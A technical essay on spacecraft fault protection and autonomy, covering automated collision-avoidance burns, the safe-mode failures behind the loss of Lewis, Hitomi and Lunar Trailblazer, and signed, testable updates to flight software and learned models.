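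In 22 cases during the latest period, a satellite did not reduce the risk as intended. Poor or late predictions of the other object's path caused 19 of them, and an outage of Space-Track, the website that distributes the US military's messages, caused the other three. Five of the 19 involved newly launched satellites that had not yet been properly screened. A better planner would have made little difference, because the satellites lacked the information they needed to plan a burn. SpaceX reported these figures itself, and they exclude any danger that the system did not recognise.

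Sharing the new trajectory takes time as well. Space-Track runs its screening every eight hours, and in eight hours a burn of 1 centimetre per second moves a satellite about 860 metres. SpaceX complains that some operators share their planned paths too late or not at all, and that others publish unrealistically small uncertainties.

If both satellites in a conjunction can manoeuvre, two burns that are each sensible alone may cancel each other out. When another satellite crosses one of Starlink's orbital shells, SpaceX typically agrees that the other operator will move first, well before the conjunction. Responsibility passes to the Starlink satellite closer to the conjunction, and it can still move if the other operator has done nothing or too little.

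### Human approval and automatic burns

ESA's procedure gives specialists time to notice a bad prediction or a mistake in a proposed burn. Waiting also helps because the estimated collision risk usually falls as tracking improves. Fewer than 1 per cent of the events in ESA's database ended with a risk above 1 in 100,000, so people can examine each of these.

People could not review and approve every avoidance manoeuvre for Starlink, which made about 1,100 a day in the latest period. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take 190 hours a day, the work of about 24 people on eight-hour shifts. Approval can also arrive too late. To move the same distance along its orbit, a satellite needs a burn about ten times as large one hour before the closest approach as it does 12 hours before. It may also have no further ground contact in that last hour.

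Operators can instead approve the rules in advance. They set the threshold, the maximum burn and the permitted times, and conventional software applies these to each conjunction. A learned planner could rank several acceptable burns by propellant use or lost observing time, and the burn check would still examine the chosen one. Operators could cancel the burn before a deadline.

The software also needs a default for when ground controllers do not answer. If the conjunction data are recent and the risk is above the threshold, the satellite should carry out the burn. If the data are old, a burn may be as likely to cause a collision as to prevent one, so the satellite should normally stay on the path that others have already screened. A larger or unusual manoeuvre, such as one that permanently changes the orbit, can wait for a person to approve it because it is rarely needed within hours.

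### Safe mode before a conjunction

Safe mode is designed to keep a satellite alive until operators can recover it, but a conjunction happens at a fixed time. When fault protection starts safe mode, it usually stops stored command sequences, which may include an avoidance burn. If this happens two days before closest approach, operators may not finish recovery in time. Satellites in low orbit may recover faster than the 56-hour average for interplanetary spacecraft, but their operators still have to replan the burn.

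Letting the burn go ahead despite a fault would be dangerous, because the fault may be in a system the burn relies on. A failed attitude sensor, unlike a failed camera, can cause the thruster to point backwards, so that the burn moves the satellite 1.3 kilometres the wrong way.

Operators could store commands for an approved avoidance burn where safe mode does not delete them. Fault protection would allow the burn only if an independent sensor confirms the attitude, the propulsion system is healthy and the approved time has not passed. The burn must not depend on the learned planner, which should be off in safe mode. If any condition fails, the satellite coasts and operators can try to command a manoeuvre.

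A coasting satellite is easier for others to avoid because its path is more predictable. When Popplewell and colleagues reconstructed the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter's path, their modelled path stayed within a metre of the real one for about two weeks, until the spacecraft fired its thrusters to slow its reaction wheels. Safe modes that use thrusters to control attitude can disturb the orbit in the same way. The satellite should record every firing and report it at the next contact so operators can update the trajectory they share.

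Operators should also tell the other satellite's owner immediately that their own satellite can't maneuver. Under an arrangement like SpaceX's, the other satellite still has time to maneuver. If the other object is debris, neither object can maneuver, and whether they collide depends on the original miss distance.

Safe mode can also begin during the burn. Suppose a burn is planned to change the satellite's speed by 2 centimetres per second, which would move it about 2.6 kilometres in 12 hours. If safe mode closes the valves halfway through, the satellite will move only 1.3 kilometres. Operators will have screened the original path and the planned one, but perhaps not the path between them. The burn check should therefore also look for conjunctions after a partial burn, and fault protection should let a short burn finish unless the fault involves attitude or propulsion.

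Some satellites never regain the ability to manoeuvre. A Starlink satellite failed in June 2026 at an altitude of about 460 kilometres. The thin atmosphere there slows it down, and SpaceX estimates that it will re-enter within about ten months. At higher altitudes, a dead satellite can stay in orbit for decades or longer, and other operators have to avoid it.

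## Safe modes that failed on Lewis and Hitomi

When shields, safety cages or burn checks fail, the spacecraft depends on safe mode to preserve it until operators can help. NASA lost its Lewis satellite in 1997 because safe mode let the satellite turn its solar panels away from the Sun, and Japan lost Hitomi in 2016 because safe mode spun the satellite until it broke apart. Neither loss involved machine learning, but a spacecraft whose learned function hands over to a safe mode like these would be no better protected than Lewis or Hitomi was.

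### The unmeasured axis on Lewis

NASA launched Lewis, an Earth-observing satellite built by the company TRW, on 23 August 1997. NASA's *Lewis Spacecraft Mission Failure Investigation Board Final Report* (1998) says that TRW's specification required safe mode to keep the solar panels facing the Sun for at least 72 hours without help from the ground. Safe mode controlled the satellite with thrusters and a single gyroscope, which measured rotation about two axes but not about the third, which pointed at the Sun. TRW thought measuring rotation about the third axis was unnecessary, and a slow turn about that axis does leave the panels in full sunlight.

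The turn was dangerous because of the satellite's shape. A rigid body can spin steadily about the axis with its largest or smallest moment of inertia, but a spin about the intermediate axis is unstable, as anyone can see by tossing a book in the air. Lewis pointed its intermediate axis at the Sun. If a body spins about that axis at a rate $\Omega$, a small wobble grows exponentially at the rate:

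$$\lambda = \Omega\sqrt{\frac{(I_3-I_2)(I_2-I_1)}{I_1 I_3}}$$

Suppose a satellite's three moments of inertia are in the ratio 2:3:4. An uncontrolled wobble takes 52 minutes to grow tenfold at 0.02 revolutions per minute, but only 31 seconds at 2 revolutions per minute. The satellite can therefore look stable for hours while the spin builds up.

A slight imbalance between Lewis's thrusters probably caused the spin. As the spin grew, it disturbed the two axes that the gyroscope measured, and the thrusters fired more to hold them steady. The software shut the thrusters off if they fired for more than 225 milliseconds in any 61.4 seconds. Engineers had added this limit to save fuel and to keep a fault from spinning the satellite up. When the limit disabled the first set of thrusters, a second processor took over with a second set, and the same limit disabled those too. The satellite then had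 no attitude control, so its spin moved to the axis with the largest moment of inertia, and the solar panels turned nearly edge-on to the Sun.

Operators had already seen signs of trouble at the first contact after launch, when the backup processor was in control for no known reason and they could not play back the recorded data. On 25 August they could not contact the satellite for two orbits, then found it tilted 28 degrees away from the Sun in both pitch and yaw, with its battery 43 per cent discharged. They restored it to safe mode, watched it hold steady for four hours and went off duty.

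TRW employed only one crew, to save money, and Lewis went unattended for 12 hours. Ground stations were unavailable for seven of those hours. The final spin began about four hours after they became available again, while the operators were still away. When the operators returned, Lewis was turning at about 2 revolutions per minute and its battery was 72 per cent discharged. By the next contact, which lasted about five minutes, the battery was 82 per cent discharged. The operators commanded three one-second thruster pulses to slow the spin but addressed two of the commands incorrectly, so only one pulse fired. They never regained contact.

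TRW had simulated the safe mode for about twice the required 72 hours. It based the simulation on an earlier satellite that pointed a stable axis at the Sun and measured rotation about all three axes. The simulation assumed perfectly balanced thrusters, and a test with real hardware lasted only 100 minutes. After the loss, engineers added a thruster imbalance to the simulation, and it reproduced the spin. A commercial satellite with a very similar design already used several gyroscopes in safe mode, because an analysis on that project had revealed the instability.

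### Hitomi's false rotation

Hitomi was a 2.7-tonne X-ray telescope that the Japanese space agency, JAXA, launched in February 2016. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) traces the telescope's loss to its attitude software, which indicated that the spacecraft was rotating when it was not.

Hitomi's gyroscopes measured rotation quickly but with a small, steady error called a bias. A star tracker measured the spacecraft's attitude, and a Kalman filter compared the two to estimate the bias. After each turn to a new target, the software reset the filter with a high gain so it would settle quickly and leave more time for observing. The reset briefly made the bias estimate much too large, until star tracker data corrected it.

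On 26 March the star tracker dropped out just after the reset, and the bias estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees per hour. The software therefore calculated that the satellite was rotating when it was not. It used the reaction wheels to counter this rotation, which made the satellite start rotating.

The star tracker was soon working again, but the software rejected its readings if they differed from the software's own estimate by more than 1 degree. At 21.7 degrees per hour, the error reaches 1 degree in less than three minutes, and the tracker had been out for up to four. From then on, the software rejected the only measurement that could have corrected its estimate.

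| Japanese time, 26 March | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:02–03:13 | Last contact with everything normal, as the turn begins |
| About 04:10 | False rotation estimate appears, and the satellite starts to turn at about 22° per hour |
| 05:49–06:02 | Telemetry shows low power and a wrong attitude |
| 07:31–07:44 | Attitude still wrong |
| 09:52–10:04 | Last telemetry: panels about 123° from the Sun, wheels at 112 N·m·s of momentum |
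| 10:06–10:10 (estimated) | Thruster-based safe mode begins |
| About 10:37 (estimated) | Satellite breaks apart |

Hitomi also carried coarse Sun sensors, which could have revealed the error. The designers did not let these sensors trigger safe mode because they were accurate only within 20 degrees of the Sun. Normal observations could be up to 30 degrees off, and false alarms would have wasted observing time. The software instead checked the Sun's direction using its own attitude estimate, which was wrong. A wide-angle sensor with a 30-degree limit would have detected the error by about 07:00, three hours before safe mode began, even if the satellite had started 30 degrees off and turned toward the Sun before turning away from it.

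JAXA had also considered having the spacecraft respond automatically if the filter kept rejecting star tracker data, but left this to ground operators without giving them clear instructions. On the day, operators commanded the turn at the end of a contact, so they could not watch it finish. They used the later passes over foreign stations only to measure the satellite's distance, and nobody acted on the telemetry.

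Meanwhile, the wheels kept gaining momentum from outside torques. Magnetorquers normally remove this momentum, but they worked poorly because the software calculated their commands from the wrong attitude. When the momentum reached the limit of 120 N·m·s, the software flagged wheel control as failed and switched to the thrusters.

The choice of trigger made the response riskier. An alarm based on the Sun's angle could have started a gentler safe mode that used the wheels and reset the bias estimate. The software instead waited until the wheels were full, which left only the thrusters to control the spacecraft's attitude.

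### Thrusters that fired the wrong way

Hitomi's thrusters were using values that operators had sent on 28 February, after the satellite extended a boom carrying some of its instruments. Extending the boom changed its mass distribution, so a support company calculated a new table of how long each thruster should fire for a requested turn. One tool produced some values as negative numbers, and the operator had to enter them into a second tool as positive ones. The operator was doing this for the first time, had no manual and left them negative. A colleague was supposed to test the table in a simulator but did not understand that the new values needed checking. JAXA approved the upload without confirming that anyone had done the test.

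JAXA illustrates the result with simplified numbers. Suppose the software requests a turn of 100 units in the negative direction about one axis:

| Thruster | Correct firing time | Time from the wrong table | Time after the fuel-saving step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | −100 | 0 |

Firing all four thrusters equally does not turn the satellite, so the software saves fuel by subtracting the smallest firing time from all four. Here the smallest is −100, so subtracting it adds 100 to each. Thrusters 1 and 3 then fire, which turns the satellite in the positive direction. As a result, every attempt to slow a positive rotation sped it up.

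Before safe mode started, Hitomi was turning at about 0.006 degrees per second. JAXA calculates that the boom would break off at 125 degrees per second about the same axis, and the solar panels at 150. The satellite broke apart roughly half an hour after the thrusters took over. The safe mode switched to backup sensors, a backup computer and backup thrusters, as designed, but working hardware could not compensate for the wrong table.

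### Lunar Trailblazer's repeated resets

NASA's Lunar Trailblazer, a small spacecraft meant to map water on the Moon, failed the day after its launch on 26 February 2025. A review board reported its findings that August, and they became public after a freedom of information request, according to NPR's *NASA lost a lunar spacecraft one day after launch* (2026). The findings contain no mention of machine learning.

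Lunar Trailblazer's safe mode used a fixed value with the wrong sign to point the solar panels, according to NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025). NPR reports that the panels faced directly away from the Sun. Operators found the error and corrected the pointing, but did not save the correction in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents through a reset, so the panels turned away from the Sun again after each reset.

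Fault protection caused some of those resets. Its threshold for excess voltage was wrong, so it raised four false alarms. A specialist had worked out the right value before launch, but it never reached the software. The response to the alarm was supposed to stop safe mode's command sequence, but its abort command did not work with the flight software. The response and safe mode's sequence then both tried to move the panels, and the computer rebooted.

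The resets also left the radio misconfigured. For four hours operators could detect its signal and had the corrections ready to send, but the spacecraft could not receive commands. After the third reset the radio started correctly, but the spacecraft ran out of power within five minutes. The board believes the team could have recovered from any one of the faults, given enough time.

### What has to be independent

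These losses show that a separate computer is only one part of an independent safe mode.

| Part | Failure | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Lewis did not measure rotation about its Sun axis | Measure the Sun's direction and rotation about every axis |
| Estimator | Hitomi rejected correct star tracker data | Start a new estimate from fresh readings |
| Trigger | Hitomi checked the Sun's angle with its own wrong estimate | Use a Sun sensor, panel current or battery voltage directly |
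| Actuators | Hitomi's wheels were full when safe mode began | Start early enough for the wheels to absorb more momentum |
| Processor | Lewis's backup applied the same thruster limit | Use a separate processor with a separately designed program |
| Memory | Lunar Trailblazer kept returning to a wrong value | Keep tested settings, including corrections, through a reset |
| Power | Resets of Lunar Trailblazer's power unit switched off its radio | Keep the receiver and safe-mode computer powered |
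| Parameters | Hitomi's thruster table was wrong | Test every value in the safe mode that will use it |

The actuator requirement also applies to a neural network that steers the satellite. A limit on wheel momentum should stop the network well before the wheels saturate, so that safe mode can still use them.

### A safe mode in the attitude electronics

NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center gave its Sun-observing satellite, the Solar Dynamics Observatory (SDO), a safe mode that meets several of these requirements. SDO's attitude control normally runs on one of two main processors, but the safe mode, called Safehold, runs on a different processor in the electronics that connect to the sensors and reaction wheels. Safehold can command the wheels without using the satellite's main data bus, so it can still turn the solar panels towards the Sun if the main processors crash or the bus jams. A second,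 identical set of these electronics serves as a backup.

Safehold also started with different sensors. *The Use of a Gyroless Wheel-Tach Controller in SDO Safehold Mode* describes a controller that uses coarse Sun sensors and wheel speeds instead of gyroscopes. Successive Sun readings show how fast the satellite is tilting away from the Sun, but not how fast it is rotating about the line to the Sun, which Lewis also left unmeasured. Safehold estimates this rotation from the wheel speeds, which change because the control system has to shift momentum from one wheel to another as the satellite turns.

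The engineers found that this design had control problems during eclipses, when the sensors have no Sun to measure, so they compared the options and added gyroscopes. This made Safehold better at surviving an eclipse but also added another component that could give false readings. A version that uses gyroscopes when their readings agree with the other sensors, and can hold a safe attitude without them, would keep much of the original independence.

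Other missions have separated safe mode from different parts of the spacecraft. *A Zero-Gyro Safemode Controller for HST* (Markley and Nelson, 1992) describes a mode that keeps the Hubble Space Telescope supplied with power without using its rate gyroscopes. For the X-ray telescope XMM-Newton, ESA's operators designed a new safe mode to run on the central computer so that it would not depend on the attitude computer.

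### Keeping safe mode simple

NASA's *FM Peer Review Day 2* (2013), a mission review for the spacecraft now called Parker Solar Probe, summarised safe mode in three actions: turn to a safe attitude, stop trying to send science data over the high-rate radio link, and switch off unnecessary loads. The spacecraft also needs to keep a radio link, but most other functions can wait for ground controllers.

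Designers add functions to a safe mode to solve real problems. SDO needed to survive eclipses, and Lewis needed protection from runaway thrusters. But the thruster limit on Lewis left the spacecraft without control, when it could have switched to a slow, stable spin about the axis with the largest moment of inertia, with its panels facing the Sun. Hitomi's fuel-saving step was harmless with a correct table, but with an incorrect one it turned negative firing times, which are impossible and easy to reject, into plausible commands.

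Additions can also conflict. Lunar Trailblazer had two parallel systems with authority over safing, and NASA reports that Lockheed Martin, which built the spacecraft, had not examined what happened when its sequences ran at the same time. One component should decide which response runs, and no other response should be able to move the same equipment until that response finishes.

A good test for whether a function belongs in safe mode is whether the spacecraft would be lost without it before operators could intervene. Choosing observations, diagnosing the fault and returning to normal operations fail this test, so a learned function for any of them should stay outside safe mode.

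### Parameters that must change

The Aerospace Corporation, a US research organisation, publishes SPARTA, a catalogue of attacks on spacecraft and defences against them. SPARTA's *Complete compromise or corruption of running state* describes a cyber-safe mode, in which a spacecraft under attack shuts down nonessential systems and runs from trusted software. One requirement is that this software and its configuration "shall not be modifiable", so that an attacker who takes over the normal flight software cannot corrupt the software needed for recovery. The same rule would protect safe mode from a malfunctioning learned function.

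Hitomi seems at first to support this rule, because the satellite was safer before operators changed the thruster table. If the boom increased the satellite's moment of inertia by half, for example, a thruster pulse based on the old value would have changed the rotation in the right direction but by only two-thirds of the intended amount, and later pulses could have made up the difference. An outdated table would probably have been much less dangerous than one with the wrong signs, unless the slower response made the boom vibrate.

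A fixed table makes a failed thruster harder to handle. In JAXA's simplified example, thrusters 1 and 3 together turn the satellite about one axis, and their unwanted torques about the other two cancel. If thruster 1 fails, thruster 3 alone turns the satellite about all three axes. Safe mode then needs a table that leaves out the failed thruster or uses the backup set of thrusters.

Lunar Trailblazer shows the opposite danger to Hitomi. Its default value was wrong from the start, so a strict ban on changes would have made the error permanent. SPARTA's description of the countermeasure is less strict than the requirement. It bars ordinary commands and normal flight software from changing the protected copy, but allows updates through a separately authorised process that keeps a recoverable trusted version.

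Engineers can prepare for most foreseeable changes by storing and testing several tables before launch, such as one for a folded boom, one for an extended boom and one for each set of thrusters. Operators then change only a selector, which is also protected. An attacker or a mistaken command could still choose the wrong table but could not create one with reversed signs. JAXA similarly recommends that operators normally use parameters verified before launch, and send others only after testing them in a simulator or an equivalent system.

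Unforeseen changes still need a signed update that operators can roll back to the previous version. A hardware lock can keep the memory read-only except while operators install the update. The previous version may also be wrong, as it was on Lunar Trailblazer, so operators need to be able to replace the default as well as make a temporary correction.

### Tests after a physical change

Lunar Trailblazer's engineers missed the sign error although they had tested the motors that turned the panels. The motors moved clockwise on a positive command, as documented, but the flight software was written for the opposite. Someone noted that the two panels turned in opposite directions, then closed the issue, remarking that the software accounted for it. The engineers never tested the complete chain with the final software. Just before shipping, they loaded a new safe-mode configuration and ran a shortened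 test, but the panels could not move at that stage.

A useful test is to run safe mode's own software with a known Sun direction and check which way the panels turn. In orbit, engineers can confirm the result by measuring the current from the panels.

After a boom extends, operators can test the thrusters during a ground contact by requesting a small turn in each direction about all three axes, then comparing the gyroscope readings with the request. They need to test all six directions because on Hitomi only the values for negative turns were wrong, so a test of the three positive turns would have passed. Each test should allow only one short pulse, small enough for the reaction wheels to absorb if it goes the wrong way. Safe mode should keep using the old table of thruster values until the new one passes.

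Lewis's instability took hours to develop, so a pulse test would not have revealed it. Operators could have used a second gyroscope to measure the unmonitored rotation, since even a slow but steady increase would have been a warning. They gained false confidence from watching the satellite point at the Sun for four hours.

### When stopping is dangerous

Safe mode normally stops whatever a spacecraft is doing, but a spacecraft that stops braking on arrival can fly past its destination. On 20 December 1998, NASA's NEAR spacecraft began the largest of the burns it needed to enter orbit around the asteroid Eros. As *The NEAR Rendezvous* recounts, the burn aborted almost as soon as the main engine ignited, and the spacecraft entered safe mode. Less than a minute later it began to turn abnormally, and contact was lost for 27 hours. NEAR therefore did not enter orbit until February 2000.

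At a planet there may be no second chance. A spacecraft that approaches from far away arrives faster than the planet's escape speed, $v_{\text{esc}}$, and has to slow below it to stay. If $v_\infty$ is its speed relative to the planet while still far away, the smallest change in speed that leads to capture is approximately:

$$\Delta v_{\min} = \sqrt{v_\infty^2 + v_{\text{esc}}^2} - v_{\text{esc}}$$

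A spacecraft approaching Mars at 2.7 kilometres per second, with an escape speed of 4.75 kilometres per second at its closest point, must slow by about 0.71 kilometres per second to be captured. Suppose the planned burn slows it by 1 kilometre per second over 27 minutes. If the braking is steady, the spacecraft is captured after about 19 minutes. It escapes if safe mode stops the engine after 10 minutes, but if the engine runs for 22 minutes, it stays in a larger orbit than planned, which operators can correct later.

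Fault protection therefore has to keep the burn going until capture. Parker Solar Probe's design allowed burns only with full attitude control, which suits a manoeuvre that can wait. An orbit insertion can't wait, so the spacecraft should switch to a backup gyroscope or computer and continue. It must save its progress in memory that survives a reset, so that the backup computer can calculate how much braking remains. In the example, the spacecraft can lose almost eight minutes of thrust and still be captured, which is enough time for a fast restart but not for ground operators to diagnose a fault.

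Before the burn, engineers should disable automatic responses to faults that can wait, such as a broken camera. A few faults still justify stopping the engine, because continuing would make things worse. For example, if the spacecraft has turned so far that the engine no longer slows it down, fault protection should pause the burn, correct the attitude and resume. A conventional timer should restore the normal responses afterwards, even if the burn software has crashed.

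A learned anomaly detector should not be able to interrupt an orbit insertion burn, because its training data probably includes no real telemetry from one and it could flag a healthy engine as faulty.

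## Authenticated updates to flight software and models

ESA let a security team from the aerospace company Thales break into OPS-SAT, the agency's orbiting software testbed. ESA reports that the team uploaded software that looked harmless but contained a vulnerability, and later used that vulnerability to reach the satellite's control layer, which is normally closed to experimenters. They replaced an image from the camera and turned the satellite away from its intended attitude. According to Savage in *Thales seizes control of satellite in cyber-security exercise*, the four-person team had started with standard access rights. ESA and Thales presented the results in Paris in April 2023.

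ESA supervised the exercise and kept control throughout. The team first tried its software on an identical copy of the satellite on the ground. In orbit, the compromised software ran only in working memory, which ESA cleared before returning the satellite to its previous software. OPS-SAT also had a built-in system that monitored its health and kept it recoverable. The exercise is weak evidence of what a stranger could do, because the team had inside information and outside groups cannot run their own programs on any other ESA satellite.

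An authenticated update is new software, parameters or model weights that a spacecraft accepts only after a cryptographic check of their origin and integrity. This check keeps out unauthorized senders and damaged files, but it would not have stopped the attack on OPS-SAT, because the satellite was meant to accept software from experimenters. A spacecraft therefore also has to limit what accepted software can do and keep a clean copy to return to. It needs the same safeguards for a neural network from an approved supplier, because the network can contain a hidden fault.

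### Weaknesses in satellites already flying

Many satellites do not even check the sender. In *Space Odyssey* (2023), Willbold, Schloegel and colleagues analysed the firmware, or built-in software, of three satellites in low orbit. They found security-critical vulnerabilities in all three and often a lack of proper access protection. Three satellites are a small sample, but the team also surveyed 19 professional developers for a broader view.

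In a later study, *SatBleed*, Planta, Rederlechner and colleagues (2026) examined ready-made radio modules for small satellites from vendors whose products have flown on more than a hundred missions. They compared the weaknesses they found with public telemetry and inferred, without testing the satellites themselves, that at least 28 in orbit are probably open to a complete and lasting takeover. One flaw could expose cryptographic keys held at ground stations, which would let an attacker get past even sound encryption. None of the modules had a fallback that could withstand an attacker who had already taken over the module.

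Fixing such flaws in orbit is difficult. Planta and colleagues warn that a faulty update to the radio can cut the only link through which operators could correct it. In *An Empirical Security Analysis of Open-Source Software Used in Onboard Satellite Systems*, Idan, Cohen Galor and colleagues (2026) searched 126 public code collections for any means of updating the software after deployment. They found one in 48 of them, 17 of which relied on a larger framework to provide it. A mission that uses one of the other 78 may still add its own update method.

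Idan and colleagues also ran automated security scanners on the code. In payload and mission software, 46.5 per cent of the findings concerned the supply chain, such as outdated external libraries, compared with 3 per cent in the software for the main computer. Learned functions often run on payload computers and depend on such libraries, so their updates have to cover the libraries as well as the weights. The team checked a sample of 360 findings and found that about 22 per cent were false alarms, but did not establish whether an attacker could exploit the rest.

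### What link security protects and what a signature adds

The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), through which space agencies agree on common data formats, has a standard called Space Data Link Security. It protects frames, the short blocks of data that travel over the radio link. The ground and the spacecraft share a secret key $k$, and the ground adds a tag to each frame:

$$t = \text{MAC}_k(h \,\|\, n \,\|\, m)$$

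Here $m$ is the frame's content, $h$ is the protected part of its header, $n$ is a sequence number, and $\|$ means joining end to end. MAC stands for message authentication code, a calculation whose result nobody can feasibly predict without the key. The spacecraft repeats the calculation and rejects the frame if the resulting tag differs from the one it received. The standard also allows encryption, which hides the content.

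An attacker who records a genuine command could send it again later, with its correct tag. To prevent such replays, the spacecraft remembers the last sequence number it accepted and requires the next one to be higher, but only by up to a set amount $W$:

$$n_{\text{last}} < n \le n_{\text{last}} + W$$

This protection covers a file only from when the ground adds the tag to when the spacecraft checks it. If someone alters the file on a mission control computer before the tag is added, it still receives a valid tag. The link's check cannot detect a bit that radiation flips after the file reaches the spacecraft's memory. Anyone who obtains the shared key can also produce valid frames.

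Signing the file closes most of these gaps. The people who approve a release calculate the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. They sign the hash with a private key on a computer that has no network connection. The spacecraft holds only the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them, so an attacker who steals it from a satellite or ground station still cannot sign anything. The signature stays with the file, so the spacecraft can check it again whenever it loads the software.

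Spacecraft need link security even when updates are signed, because short commands, such as an order to fire a thruster, usually carry no signature, and an old release still has a valid signature after engineers have found a flaw in it.

### Weights, scaling, thresholds and permissions

The signed file for a learned function has to contain everything that determines what the network does on board, because correct new weights can still fail when used with old settings.

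Suppose a network takes battery voltage as an input. Ordinary code first subtracts 28 volts from the reading and divides the result by a scaling constant. The old network used a constant of 2, but engineers trained the new one with 0.5, so a reading of 27 volts should reach it as −2. If an update replaces the weights but not the constant, every file still passes its integrity check, but the reading arrives as −0.5 and the network treats a clear drop in voltage as a minor fluctuation.

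Retraining an anomaly detector can also make its alarm threshold wrong. If the new forecast errors are half as large, a threshold set for the old errors will miss faults that the old detector caught, and if they are larger, it will raise more false alarms.

The update package should also include permissions, because returning to an earlier version must restore that version's permissions. If version 7 of a scheduler may request turns but version 6 could only report, returning to version 6 with the new permissions would give it authority that nobody approved. The command gateway should keep its own list of what each version may request, and the permissions in the package may be narrower than that list but never broader. Any increase in permissions needs separate approval, even if the model's weights haven't changed.

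A short signed list, called a manifest, can define the package by giving its version number, the hash of every file, the flight software it works with and the satellite it is meant for. When engineers change only a threshold, they sign a new manifest that refers to the same weights by their hash, so operators do not have to resend the weights.

### From approval to activation

When a satellite replaces version 6 of its learned scheduler with version 7, for example, each stage of the update catches only some errors.

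| Stage | Error it can catch | Error that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and hashes | An unapproved sender or a damaged file | A mistake that the engineers signed |
| Stored test inputs | Wrong scaling, or arithmetic that differs on the flight computer | Poor choices in unfamiliar situations |
| Shadow mode | Unsafe or pointless requests on live data | Effects that appear only when the satellite carries out the requests |
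| Trial activation | Crashes and a lost radio link | Faults that take months to appear |

Two people should have to approve the release, each with a separate key. Before signing, a second engineer can rebuild the package from the recorded code, weights and settings and compare its hash with the original package's. This catches a file altered on one computer, but not a mistake in the training data, which both packages would share.

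The satellite stores version 7 in an inactive slot, a part of memory that the running software does not use, so version 6 keeps working if the upload stops halfway. The scheduler must not be able to write to either slot, because a faulty version could overwrite its replacement.

Once the file is complete, the satellite checks the signature and every hash, and checks that version 7 is meant for this satellite and its current flight software. It then runs the network on stored inputs and compares the outputs with those engineers obtained on the ground, much as Advanced Space did with SigmaZero. The test should load the files the same way the flight software will, because an incorrect file path stopped the first test of the manoeuvre planner on CAPSTONE.

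Version 7 then runs in shadow mode beside version 6. Engineers compare the two versions' choices and count how many of version 7's requests the shield would have blocked. Running both takes more processor time, memory and power. On a small computer, operators can alternate between the versions or run version 7 on recorded data during idle periods, but the trial then takes longer or covers fewer situations.

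Activation should require a separate command, so that completing an upload cannot start new software in the middle of a manoeuvre. A good time to send that command is the beginning of a long contact, when the battery is charged and no conjunction is expected. If version 7 of the learned scheduler misses its deadlines or the gateway rejects too many of its requests, the flight software switches it off and follows a schedule from the ground. It can do this immediately because the satellite can operate without a learned scheduler.

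An update to the flight software itself is riskier, because the satellite cannot just switch that software off. The boot loader, the small program that starts the computer, therefore marks the new version as on trial. A separate hardware timer restarts the computer with the old version unless the ground confirms the new one in time. The confirmation should reach the satellite through the new software, since this proves that the satellite can still receive commands, which a health report from the software alone would not.

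The timer has to allow for missed contacts. With one contact every 12 hours, a limit of 30 hours gives operators at least two chances to confirm. If both slots fail, the boot loader starts a known-good image, a protected copy of tested software that can keep the satellite safe and accept a new upload. SPARTA recommends that the spacecraft authenticate this copy and verify its integrity before using it, which guards against replacement by an attacker and damage from radiation.

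Going back to the old version can fail because of stored data. For example, if the new software has rewritten the table of ground contacts in a new format, the old software may crash when it reads the table. The satellite should keep a copy of such data from before the update and restore it with the old software. Operators then have to resend any changes they made since the copy.

### An authorised command to Viking 1

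NASA lost contact with its Viking 1 lander on Mars after operators sent a routine update that contained a mistake. The lander had worked since July 1976, but its batteries were losing capacity. Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, recounts that operators sent a new battery-charging sequence on 19 November 1982 and never received the expected signal from the lander.

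The team first suspected that a protective switch in the power system had opened. It then realised that the new sequence had overwritten the pointing instructions for the main antenna, so the antenna was no longer following the Earth. One of the lander's two receivers had already failed, and the other was permanently connected to this antenna, so the mistake affected communication in both directions.

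Mission staff normally checked the bit pattern of each command before transmission. Like a digital signature today, this check could confirm that the lander would receive what the engineers had written, but it could not reveal that they had written it to the wrong place. Hitomi's thruster table was another authorised upload with wrong contents.

Since January 1982, the lander had also had a stored backup program that would start transmissions automatically if the lander received nothing from the ground for eight contact intervals, or about two months. Engineers had added it in case the last receiver failed. The backup used the same antenna and pointing instructions, so the mistake probably disabled it too, in a common-cause failure. Ground stations listened for the automatic signal in February 1983 and detected nothing.

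Operators also made mistakes while trying to recover the lander. In early December, they sent three sets of commands without a required sequence of idle bits, which made all three invalid. Later they transmitted at high power and tried to restart the computer, close the switch and move the antenna to a known position. They gave up in March 1983. Because nobody heard from the lander again, the overwritten instructions remain the likely but unproven explanation.

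The flight software could have caught the mistake before it did any harm by checking each update against a list of the memory areas that kind of update may change. It would then have refused a battery update that wrote to the antenna's area. Testing the update on the ground, in a simulator with a copy of the lander's full memory, could also have shown the conflict.

A trial period would also have given the lander a way to recover. Viking's contacts were seven or eight days apart. If the lander had kept the old contents of every changed memory location and restored them after, say, 20 days without a command, the antenna would have resumed following the Earth, provided the computer and batteries still worked. A trial period needs spare memory, though, and a long gap in contact for some other reason could undo a good update.

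A mistake in an authorised command did far less harm on Magellan, NASA's radar-mapping spacecraft at Venus. JPL's *Magellan command error cause lost of four mapping orbits* reports that operators sent the files for a routine radar update too close together. The spacecraft entered safe mode, turned its main antenna towards the Earth and switched off the radar. Operators kept contact and lost only four orbits of mapping.

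### Blocking old versions without blocking recovery

Automatic return to an old version can conflict with security. Suppose version 7 of the flight software fixes a vulnerability in version 6. Version 6 still has a valid signature, so an attacker who can command an update could reinstall it and exploit the vulnerability. The usual defence is to store a minimum version number that can only be increased. Once operators raise it to 7, the boot loader will not load version 6.

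Two months later, the satellite enters a season of long eclipses, and version 7 crashes each time the battery heaters switch on. Version 6 would work, but the security measure now prevents the satellite from accepting it. If version 7 never runs long enough to receive version 8, the operators lose the satellite.

One remedy is to raise the minimum version only after version 7 has been through eclipses, manoeuvres and at least one entry into safe mode. The vulnerability remains exploitable until then, so if strangers can already reach it by radio, waiting months may be more dangerous than raising the minimum sooner.

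Engineers can shorten the wait by adding only the security repair to the old software and releasing it as version 6.1. The satellite stores 6.1 in its second slot before operators raise the minimum. The boot loader checks a separate security number against that minimum, and 6.1 and 7 have the same number, so the satellite can return to familiar software that no longer has the vulnerability. This requires a second round of testing and a second upload.

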